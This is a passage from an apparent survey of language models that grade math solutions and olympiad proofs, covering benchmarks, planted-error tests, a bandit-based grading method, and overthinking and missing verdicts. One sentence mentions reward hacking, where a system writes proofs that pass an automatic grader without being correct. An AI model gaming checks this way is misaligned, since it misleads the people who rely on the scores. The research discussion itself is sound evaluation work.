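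Among prompted models, larger ones scored much higher. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.1, while the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 52.7. The first reasoning models brought another large gain, with o1-mini averaging 87.9 with one answer per solution. Its score also fell less than the others' as problems got harder, dropping 11 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, compared with 26 for GPT-4o and 27 for QwQ-32B-Preview. Its Omni-MATH score of 82.4 is a harmonic mean of two accuracies, both of which must be at least 70% to produce that score, so o1-mini located at least 70% of the first errors in the flawed solutions. It would probably miss more errors in a newer model's work, though, given the effect of solver strength that Zhou and colleagues found.

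### Olympiad problems, with and without a reference

Models can judge final answers to olympiad problems accurately when they are given the correct answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the answer to each problem and asked whether a solution's final answer matched. This takes some judgment because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "all real numbers except −4" and a union of two intervals. On 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the judge accepted 1 of the 275 answers that humans marked wrong and rejected 8 of the 525 they marked right, a balanced accuracy of 99%.

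Checking the reasoning behind a known answer is harder. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B confirm the final answer and then check that each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. Its verdicts were right on 93.5% of 200 random solutions. The researchers compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and settled the disagreements by hand, so this figure doesn't account for mistakes that both models made. They chose problems with known answers because they thought judges of complete proofs were too prone to bias, and the strongest judges were too expensive to run on everything.

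For proofs, Luong and colleagues built another grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. They tested it on IMO-ProofBench, which has 60 problems, some as hard as the hardest at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human experts had marked each proof from 0 to 7. The grader's scores had a correlation with the experts' of 0.93 to 0.96 across 14 public models and 0.87 across 170 internal models.

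These correlations compare models' overall scores, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the grader marks a single proof. A grader that gave every model two marks too many would still have a correlation of 1, and random errors on individual proofs mostly cancel in an average over many problems. Luong and colleagues used human marks for all their main results on proofs.

In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), Olympiad medalists, problem writers and mathematicians marked proofs from one full run each of systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, without knowing which system had written which proof. Their marks agreed closely with those of an automatic grader that had detailed reference solutions and marking schemes. The paper recommends treating any divergence between human and automatic marks as a possible sign of reward hacking, where a system produces proofs that pass an automatic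 check without being correct.

IMO-GradingBench, also from Luong and colleagues, tests how accurately a judge marks individual proofs. It contains 1,000 expert-marked solutions to the 30 harder problems in IMO-ProofBench. The judge has to sort them into correct (7 marks), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). The four groups are about equal in size, so guessing would get 25% right.

The even split between correct and incorrect proofs also makes correct ones more common than they would be for a user, so a judge's acceptances would be less reliable in practice. On those 30 problems, GPT-5 earned 20% of the available marks in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4 earned 2.9% the month before.

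*Hard2Verify* (2025) again tests the judging of individual steps, using open-ended problems from very recent olympiads and solutions from leading models. It labels every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, so steps 1 and 2 of the baker's solution would both be labeled wrong. A judge that overlooks one early error is therefore likely to misjudge all the steps that depend on it.

Two untrained Qwen3.5 models agreed with expert graders much less when they had no reference solution or marking scheme. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested the models on ProofBench, a set of model-written competition proofs with expert marks that Ma and colleagues built in 2025. ProofBench is separate from IMO-ProofBench. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, agreement with the experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.80 for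 the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.70 for the 9-billion-parameter model. Without them, it was 0.49 and 0.47.

### Planted errors in six olympiad problems

Ospanov and colleagues also built a test to show which mistakes a grader can catch. They planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each error was meant to lose the solution specific marks under the marking scheme. The test has 48 solutions, including a few with no error. Of the 71 errors they list, 27 are logical gaps and 18 are misapplied theorems. The rest include wrong constructions, slips in calculation and incomplete justifications.

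Two experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Human graders agree more often when they only have to decide between right and wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% for that task.

They tested 20 models, mostly in thinking mode. The models saw a reference solution and the marking scheme in one setting, and only the problem and the proof in the other. Each model marked each proof 16 times. The table shows the kappa with each model's most frequent mark for a proof taken as its verdict, along with the average number of marks by which the model was too generous (+) or too strict (−).

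| Model | Kappa, with reference | Kappa, without | Average error, with reference | Average error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.38 | +0.63 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.54 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 0.52 | 0.40 | +1.23 | −0.13 |
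| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.46 | +1.81 | −0.31 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.79 |

Averaging the 16 marks instead of taking the most frequent one produced the highest figures in the study. With a reference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.69, just under the 0.70 that some guidance on automated scoring in education treats as acceptable. Without a reference, GPT-5-mini did best, at 0.53. Its marks differed from the human grade by 1.6 on average and were within one mark of it for 54% of the solutions. The two experts differed from each other by 0.6 marks on average.

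The ranking of the models is uncertain because the test used 48 solutions to six problems. When GPT-5 marked the same solutions repeatedly with a reference, its kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.06, as large as many of the gaps in the table. The poor results without a reference are more certain, because none of the 14 model versions tested that way came near the experts' kappa of 0.76.

Ospanov and colleagues may not have tested the strongest graders. They left out Claude Opus 4.6, which they had used to write training data, because models tend to favor their own output. They also didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, which Petrov and colleagues tested as a writer of proofs. But among the models they did test, newer and stronger ones weren't reliably better graders. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts more than Gemini 3 Pro Preview did in both settings, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly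 better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The group also included two versions of Prometheus 2, a model trained to evaluate other models' output. Given a reference and a marking scheme, both had a kappa close to zero. They are older models, and their outputs of at most 1,024 tokens left little room for reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence against training in general, but it does show that a model trained as a judge can be useless for checking proofs.

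### How a marking scheme can mislead

GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.5 agreed with the experts more without a reference than with one. For one solution to problem 4, which the experts gave 2 marks, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 1.94 without the marking scheme. It found four faults in the proof, including a false claim that a figure was a rectangle. With the scheme, it gave the full 7 marks in all 16 attempts. One item in the scheme required a proof that a certain point was the center of a circle. Kimi-K2.5 awarded the marks because the solution included a claimed proof of this, although that proof relied on steps the model had rejected without the scheme.

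Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to how a marking scheme divides the work. The grader considers one item at a time and looks for text that matches it, so a flawed proof that mentions the right theorems in the right order will match most items. A grader without the scheme has to follow the whole argument, so it is more likely to notice that an early error undermines a later step. They found that larger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reliably took an error into account when grading later items.

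Planted errors probably make this failure more common, because the solutions started out as correct proofs and keep much of the structure and wording that the marking scheme describes. A model's own failed attempt might use a different method and match very little of the scheme. This may partly explain why Qwen3.5-27B, which reached 0.80 on ProofBench, did so much worse here.

Marks this lenient can still correlate well with the correct ones. On a second set of solutions, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors, GPT-4o ranked the proofs in roughly the right order, and its marks had a correlation of 0.53 with the intended ones. But it passed work that deserved few marks, giving 3.4 marks too many on average, so its kappa was only 0.12.

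### Voting, and arguing for every mark

In this study, taking a majority vote over 16 attempts raised kappa by only about 5% relative to a single attempt when the models had a reference. Voting would remove most of a grader's errors if they were random, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the same mark in all its attempts on 38 of the 48 solutions, so there was little for a vote to correct. The researchers had also set the models to sample with very little randomness, which makes repeated attempts more alike. Voting might have helped more if the attempts had varied more, but not where a model was consistently too generous.

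Ospanov and colleagues therefore tried to get variety from the prompts. Their method, MABGrader, asks the model to write the best possible defense of each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a defense is from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1. Because ratings vary, the program collects 16 and decides after each one which defense to rate next.

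This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. After rating each defense once, the program picks the mark *g* with the highest value of

$$\bar r_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

Here $\bar r_g$ is the average reward for that mark so far, *N*<sub>g</sub> is the number of times the judge has rated it, *t* is the current round, and *c*, set to 0.25, controls how much the program explores. Suppose that in round 10 the defense of 7 has two rewards averaging 0.875, and the defense of 5 has one reward of 0.75. The values are 1.25 for 7 and 1.29 for 5, so the judge rates the defense of 5 again before the defense of 7, even though 7 has the better average.

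Experts gave one solution to problem 6 a grade of 0, but the majority vote from ordinary grading by Gemini 3 Pro was 6. The proof defined its central graph incorrectly and then applied a theorem to it. The model took off marks for the definition but gave full credit for the later steps. With MABGrader, the argument for 0 was that applying a valid theorem to an incorrectly defined graph earns no credit, and the final grade was 0.

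| Model | Vote over 16 attempts | Vote with the ProofGrader prompt | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Ma and colleagues developed the ProofGrader grading method along with ProofBench. The MABGrader paper reports a 26.4% improvement over ProofGrader, which matches the average of the four relative gains. The gain is zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best grader of the four, so MABGrader brought weaker graders closer to the best one without raising the best score.

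Most of the improvement seems to come from arguing for every mark and rating the arguments repeatedly. When the researchers had Qwen3.5-27B rate each defense once and chose the highest-rated one, kappa was 0.40. Rating each defense five times raised it to 0.56. The bandit mainly saves computation, reaching 0.57 with 16 ratings in total instead of 40.

The method is also somewhat strict by design, because it breaks ties by choosing the lower mark. On a solution to problem 5 that deserved 5 marks, all 16 ordinary attempts by Gemini 3 Pro gave 7, including one that noticed the error but called it a typo. The judge then gave full reward to the defenses of both 5 and 7, so the program chose 5. A rule like this helps with graders that are too generous, but it can make them too strict. Qwen3.5-27B went from giving 1.8 marks too many to giving 1.0 too few.

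MABGrader needs a reference solution because both the defenses and the ratings depend on it. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't be used for peer review of new theorems or open-ended scientific work.

### Fine-tuning on planted errors

To see whether training would help, the same team fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on about 200 solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors. In an audit of 50 of these solutions, agreement between the intended marks and human experts' marks had a kappa of 0.78. The solutions covered four competitions, including USAMO 2025, so the trained models had seen other flawed solutions to the test problems. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the smaller model, leaving those problems out of the training data.

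| Model | With reference, untrained | With reference, trained | Without, untrained | Without, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, test problems left out of training | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Training clearly helped when the models had a reference, though leaving the test problems out of training cut the smaller model's gain by about a third. Without a reference, the trained models still agreed with the experts barely more than they would by chance.

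Training did change how generously the models marked in both settings. With a reference, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model gave 3.2 marks too many on average, and training reduced this to 0.3. Without a reference, the 27-billion-parameter model went from 3.4 marks too few to 0.2 too many. But a grader that gave every proof the same middling mark could also have a small average error, and its kappa would be zero. Without a reference, the models learned roughly how high marks should be overall, but didn't learn to tell which proofs deserved higher marks.

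The fine-tuning experiment ran all models with thinking turned off. In the main comparison, where models could generally think, the untrained Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.44 from a single attempt without a reference solution, compared with 0.06 for its trained version. With a reference solution, the trained version scored higher, at 0.47 against 0.33. For checking proofs without a reference solution, letting the general model think helped much more than this training. The experiment doesn't show how the same training would affect a model that also thinks.

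With a reference, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.70 on ProofBench, whose errors come from models' own attempts, compared with 0.02 on the planted errors. Fine-tuning on the planted errors, which do not overlap with ProofBench, raised its ProofBench score to 0.79 with a reference and from 0.47 to 0.53 without one. The 27-billion-parameter model's scores barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81 with a reference and from 0.49 to 0.48 without one, although its typical error shrank in both settings.

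## Overthinking and verdicts that never arrive

In tests by Ospanov and colleagues, thinking made Qwen3.5-27B much better at grading proofs without a reference. But long reasoning can run until the token limit cuts it off, or end in a worse verdict than the model had reached halfway through. Researchers call both problems overthinking, along with other behaviors with different causes.

### Four behaviors with one name

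The mildest form of overthinking is needless length. On the baker's problem, a judge might recompute 72 − 16 as 56, mark step 1 wrong, and then confirm the 56 in three more ways. The verdict is right, and the extra checks only waste computation.

A judge can also reverse a correct verdict. It calculates 56, then raises the possibility that the baker kept some rolls back, concludes that 64 may have been intended, and marks the solution correct. Stopping earlier would have prevented this error.

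A model loops when it repeats a sentence or the same few ideas until it reaches the token limit. Once a sentence has appeared several times, the model becomes likely to predict it again, so raising the limit only makes the loop longer.

Finally, the model may solve the problem afresh instead of checking the given solution. This can work, since a judge that gets 7 bags can reject an answer of 8. But if it then puts 7 in the box meant for yes or no, the verdict is invalid. Khalifa and colleagues saw judges do this and think it happens because the models were trained largely to solve problems.

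A tighter token limit would save money in the first case and might recover the verdict in the second, but it would not help a judge that puts the wrong thing in the answer box.

### Two judges that never finished

Khalifa and colleagues show two transcripts of judges that got stuck. In one, QwQ-32B-Preview is checking a solution to this exercise: if f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2), what is f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0)? The model confirms that f(−2) is −8 divided by −4, or 2. It then says the solution claims that −2, −1 and 0 each make the denominator zero. None of them does, and the model had just computed the first denominator as −4. It writes "Wait no!", restates the function with the words "numerator" and "denominator" where the numbers should be, and repeats that line over and over instead of marking the claim wrong.

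The other transcript is from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The solution being judged has 16 steps and evaluates

$$x = 1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{2}{1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{2}{1 + \cdots}}}}$$

Because the pattern repeats, x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/x). The judge multiplies both sides by (1 + 2/x) and gets x + 2 = 2 + 2/x, which gives x = √2. It finds an extra term in step 6 of the solution and writes that everything from there on is flawed. The equation it quotes from step 6 is false, since at x = √2 the left side is about 3.41 and the right side about 4.83.

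The judge could have given its verdict at this point, but it checked the value numerically and got 2.414, which is 1 + √2 rather than the √2 it had derived. It then rechecked its equation, redefined the expression, derived √2 again, compared that with 2.414 again, and kept repeating these steps. The equation was correct. The first denominator in the fraction equals 1 + √2, so the judge had probably stopped its numerical calculation one level too early.

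In this chain, the model sticks to its finding about step 6 but never gives a verdict, because it starts solving the problem itself and then loops. A reader of the chain would learn where the error is, but a script looking for a boxed answer would find nothing.

Wrong verdicts also come from reasoning chains that are too superficial. In a third transcript, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B checks a geometry solution that gives two angles as 45 degrees. Its reasoning includes the doubts that one line may be wrongly described, that the symmetry argument is "hand-wavy", and that 45 degrees seems oddly specific. The model accepts the solution "with some reservations" without following up on any of these doubts. That verdict was wrong, and more reasoning about any of the doubts might have helped.

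### How often untrained judges gave no verdict

Khalifa and colleagues tested four open reasoning models as judges on 2,000 solutions, 1,000 from each of the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. They prompted the models to critique each step and then give a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution.

| Judge | OlympiadBench score | Invalid verdicts | Omni-MATH score | Invalid verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
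| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 5.4 | 55.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 45.7 | 20.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 67.8 | 18.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 55.5 | 10.9% |
| Random guessing | 39.1 | – | 32.7 | – |

A second table in the paper gives a different rate of invalid verdicts for QwQ-32B-Preview on Omni-MATH, 3.2%, with the same score of 55.5.

These scores aren't comparable with the ProcessBench scores reported by Zheng and colleagues, because the judge here doesn't have to name the wrong step. The paper also seems to calculate F1 differently, probably as the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall. Zheng and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, on which guessing yes or no at random would score 50, but the paper reports 39.1 and 32.7 for random guessing.

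Invalid verdicts explain only part of the low scores. QwQ-32B-Preview had the fewest, yet it scored 12 to 22 points below R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so many of its failures must have been readable verdicts that were wrong. The smallest model gave a readable verdict on about half the OlympiadBench solutions. It scored 5, but would have scored about 28 if it had guessed on those solutions, based on the paper's figure for random guessing.

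The wording of the prompt also mattered, and the share of invalid verdicts was a poor guide to quality. When the researchers asked for the number of the first wrong step before the yes or no, QwQ-32B-Preview's scores rose to 65.4 and 69.0, but its invalid verdicts also rose, to 18.3% and 16.8%. When they asked for a boxed decision on every step, it produced far fewer invalid verdicts, 6.4% and 9.2%, but scored 40.1 and 36.6, barely better than guessing. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B varied less, and also did best when asked for the first wrong step, scoring 77.7 and 76.6 with 17.0% and 17.9% invalid.

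Studies also differ in how they score an invalid verdict. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a comparison of small judges, counts it as wrong. *Variation in Verification* counts it as half an acceptance. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) asks the judge again. Suppose a judge gives no readable verdict on 20% of solutions and is right on 85% of the rest. Its accuracy is 68% if the missing verdicts count as wrong, 78% if they count as half right, and 85% if they are left out. Asking again would also give about 85% if the later verdicts are as accurate as the others, which is unlikely if the judge mostly gets stuck on hard solutions.

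### Do long chains cause wrong verdicts?

Khalifa and colleagues plotted the length of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's verification chains. Chains with a correct verdict were mostly under 3,000 tokens. Inaccurate chains were spread more evenly, with a sharp spike between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. The researchers take this as a sign of overthinking and looping, both of which occur in the transcripts. But the plot alone can't show that length caused the errors.

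Solutions that are hard to check lead to both longer chains of reasoning and more errors. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of easy solutions and 60% of hard ones, however much it writes. It writes short chains for 90 of 100 easy solutions and for 20 of 100 hard ones. Its short chains are then right about 85% of the time and its long chains about 63% of the time. Long reasoning would look harmful in a plot of these results, although cutting it short would not change the judge's accuracy.

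*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found a confusion of this kind in research on problem solving. Earlier studies had reported that signals inside a model predict, within the first few tokens, whether an attempt will succeed. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Bulut reconstructed one of these predictors and found that its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of the problem's difficulty that ignored the attempt's text reached 0.873.

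The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts were at the same problem. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the result can only reflect differences between problems. The same applies to judges. With one verification chain per solution, as appears to be the case in the plot of chain lengths, nobody can tell whether a long chain led to the error or a hard solution led to both. To find out, researchers would have to run the judge many times on the same solution and compare its longer chains with its shorter ones.

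A token limit could also explain the spike. Khalifa and colleagues state a limit of 8,192 tokens for their fine-tuned verifier. They don't state one for the untrained judges, but a spike just below that number suggests the limit was the same. If so, many of the chains in the spike were probably cut off before reaching a verdict and counted as inaccurate. The two invalid shares for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B amount to 319 of the 2,000 chains, enough to produce a visible spike. The researchers say the long chains lower the score because the output never ends.

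Whether a higher limit would help depends on why the chains are unfinished. Bulut had two models of similar size solve competition problems from scratch, with limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Among problems that they hadn't solved almost immediately, the share that Ministral-3 3B could solve rose from 0% to 79% as the limit increased, while Gemma-4 E4B's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Ministral had mostly been running out of tokens, whereas Gemma couldn't solve most of these problems at any limit tested. A judge's chains could be unfinished for either reason, and rerunning them with a higher limit would help to show which.

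### Making a model continue

Forcing a model to keep reasoning about the same problem avoids the difficulty confound, because the researcher sets the length. Khalifa and colleagues did this with a judge on 200 solutions from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. When the judge finished, they prompted it to continue by adding "Let me double check", "Let's verify again" or "Did I miss something?", for up to four rounds of thinking. They used a different phrase each time because repeating one made the judge repeat its previous round.

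The untrained judge's score fell once its reasoning passed 16,000 tokens, while a fine-tuned verifier held up better. This is the paper's most direct evidence that extra deliberation can make a judge worse. But the test is small, and it changes more than the length of the reasoning, because an added phrase such as "Did I miss something?" also gives the model a reason to doubt its verdict. Huang and colleagues had found that the wording of a review prompt strongly affected how many right answers a model abandoned. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the phrases, which they did little to optimize. A judge that produced 20,000 tokens of reasoning unprompted might behave differently from one that was made to continue three times.

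Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used a similar method on models solving problems themselves rather than checking someone else's solution. They tested two open 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, with reasoning limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait". If it reached the limit, they made it answer from its unfinished reasoning.

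| Token limit | R1-32B, AIME | s1-32B, AIME | R1-32B, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. The gains are large up to 8,000 tokens and small after that. On a third set, MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 7,500 on the hardest, so a single limit would waste tokens on some problems and be too low for others.

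The evidence that accuracy then falls is much weaker. On the 60 AIME problems, R1-32B's accuracy drops by 0.9 percentage points from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, or about half a problem. The paper says the sampling had no randomness, but a single run can't lose half a problem. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy falls by about five questions from its peak of 55.6% at 10,000 tokens.

The paper's counts of changed answers are also hard to accept. From 12,000 tokens onward, it reports 79 changes from right to wrong on AIME and 24 from wrong to right. Those counts imply a net loss of 55 problems out of 60, yet accuracy hardly moved. Zhou, Ling and colleagues read 80 of the changes from right to wrong and report that in 54 the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it, while in 10 the text degenerated into repetition. This fits the distinction between reversal and looping, but with the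 totals in doubt, it is weak evidence of how common either is. The table is much stronger evidence that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns than that it does harm.

### Ten tokens against 8,192

If long reasoning does more harm than good, a judge that answers at once should do better. Laddha and colleagues tested this with 16 small models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models judged solutions by Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B to problems from eight datasets. Each judge made 64,824 judgments in each of two settings. In one, it had to answer with a single word, within a limit of 10 tokens. In the other, it reasoned step by step before answering, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

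Three of the models always generate reasoning before they answer. A 10-token limit would have cut them off before they reached a verdict, so the researchers tested them only with a limit of 8,192. Of the other 13, eight did better on mathematics with the 10-token limit, and eight did better on general tasks with the longer one. The table shows average accuracy for some of them on the three mathematics datasets and the three general ones.

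| Judge | Mathematics, 10 tokens | Mathematics, 8,192 | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% | 86.7% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5% | 86.0% | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |

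The five judges that did better on mathematics with long verdicts all had 3 billion parameters or fewer. For the larger judges, the losses from reasoning were mostly 1 to 3 points. Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the task, because mathematical answers are easy to verify and common-sense answers are not.

However, these judges were given the correct answer and, for the mathematics problems, usually a full reference solution. This leaves them little to gain from a long chain of reasoning, so the advantage of ten-token verdicts doesn't carry over to checking without a reference answer. Laddha and colleagues leave that harder task to future work.

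The two settings differed in instructions as well as length. The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, which is also all that counts in the study's answer key. Some recorded errors may therefore be justified rejections of flawed reasoning, as in *Variation in Verification*. This could account for some of the losses on mathematics, but probably not all of them. Qwen2.5-3B lost more than 10 points on two of the three mathematics datasets, and the researchers found that its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly sound reasoning and a wrong final answer. Reasoning through these solutions led the judge to accept their conclusions, even though the correct answer was in the prompt.

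The results on general tasks are harder to interpret. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, where a solver has to work out what a missing word in a sentence refers to. Qwen3-4B's accuracy as a judge on this task rose from 71.4% to 94.6%, which the paper attributes to the puzzles requiring step-by-step thought. But the judge had been given the right option and only needed to check whether the solution had chosen it. The answer key may also be faulty. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, eight judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 87.3% and 88.0% with long verdicts, although they too had been given the right option. A program had extracted each solution's choice, and mistakes in that extraction would limit every competent judge to the same maximum accuracy.

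The study also doesn't show how often long chains of reasoning ended without a verdict. It reports that the best judges gave readable verdicts more than 99.8% of the time. But when its script finds no verdict in the expected form, it uses the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" in the text. A chain that stopped mid-sentence would usually contain one of those words, so the script would count it as having a readable verdict.

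### When more reasoning helps a judge

Reasoning clearly improved judgment in a medical test. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines how well models notice that something is missing from AI-written clinical notes. The researchers used an automatic search to improve the judge's prompt, with reasoning turned off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens. They then ran the winning prompt, unchanged, with high reasoning effort and up to 12,000 tokens. On 151 held-out pairs of notes, the score rose from 0.546 to 0.669, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.059 to 0.189.

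Because the prompt was identical, this comparison is cleaner than one in which the instructions changed along with the budget. It also reveals a problem with searching for prompts under a tight limit. The search would discard a prompt that asked the judge to go through the consultation point by point, because the judge would have no room to do so.

The effect of more reasoning effort on grading mathematical proofs varied between models. Grayzel had model judges grade 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench with a reference solution, and compared their decisions with human marks, counting 6 or 7 as a pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the humans on 84.0% of the proofs at both its default setting and high effort, though high effort cost four times as much. The extra reasoning seems unnecessary, but a test on 200 proofs could miss a difference of a few points. GPT-OSS-120B improved a great deal with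 more effort, so developers can't assume that the right setting for one judge suits another.

In the closest comparison without a reference, from Ospanov and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose from −0.11 without thinking to 0.44 with it. The test is small and the two figures come from separate experiments, but the difference is large. A judge has more to gain from reasoning when it must find a gap in a proof unaided than when it compares a final answer with a key.

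Missing verdicts may also be less of a problem now than they were for the models that Khalifa and colleagues tested, which date from late 2024 and early 2025. In Grayzel's 2026 study, which set a limit of 32,000 tokens, fewer than 2% of calls failed to return a readable score at the first attempt. Some failed because the service was temporarily overloaded, and the rest because the chain of reasoning exceeded the limit. Running the calls again produced a score for every proof. The judges had reference solutions, which probably shortened their reasoning, so judges without them may fail to reach a verdict more often. But if their failure rate is nearly as low, fine-tuning a model mainly to make it finish would add little to what a higher token limit and a second attempt achieve.

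## Why a judge can be confidently wrong or change its verdict

A judge's verdict can be wrong, or it can change from one run to the next. In April 2026, Naik and colleagues measured both problems on olympiad proofs written by language models. They tested two leading closed models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open ones, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third human-graded set, ProofArena. The judges saw no reference solutions or marking schemes, and each judged every proof three times with each of three prompts.

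Mean balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. Naik and colleagues stress that this gap is small given the difference in size between the models. But if only one proof in ten is correct and the judge errs at the same rate on correct and incorrect proofs, about 44% of the proofs it accepts would be correct at 87.7% balanced accuracy, and about 27% at 76.6%.

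The models differed more in consistency. The smaller models were up to about 25 percentage points less likely than the closed ones to give the same verdict in all three runs. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B with its best prompt gave the same verdict all three times on 76.8% of proofs. On the rest, almost one in four, a user who asked once could have received either verdict.

Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy among the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning was the most accurate judge on average but the least consistent of the closed models. More reasoning effort made every model more consistent but didn't raise Gemini's mean accuracy. In a separate test on 400 proofs, it improved both measures for the open models. Naik and colleagues suggest that the closed models are more consistent because they get more post-training (training after the initial learning from text), which tends to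 narrow the range of a model's outputs. If so, some of their consistency comes from less varied output rather than better mathematics.

### Repeating an error or repairing it

The smaller models did worse than the closed models mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the mean difference in false rejection was only 1.1 points. To see how this happens, Naik and colleagues read verification chains that ended in false acceptance and describe two examples from GPT-OSS-120B.

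In the first case, a proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the judge repeated the faulty reasoning in its own chain and declared it valid. A simple mistake of this type is to subtract one inequality from another. The inequalities *a* > *b* and *c* > *d* don't imply that *a* − *c* > *b* − *d*. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. A judge that writes "subtracting the second inequality from the first gives *a* − *c* > *b* − *d*, which is correct" appears to check the step, but it hasn't tested it with numbers like these, which would have exposed the error.

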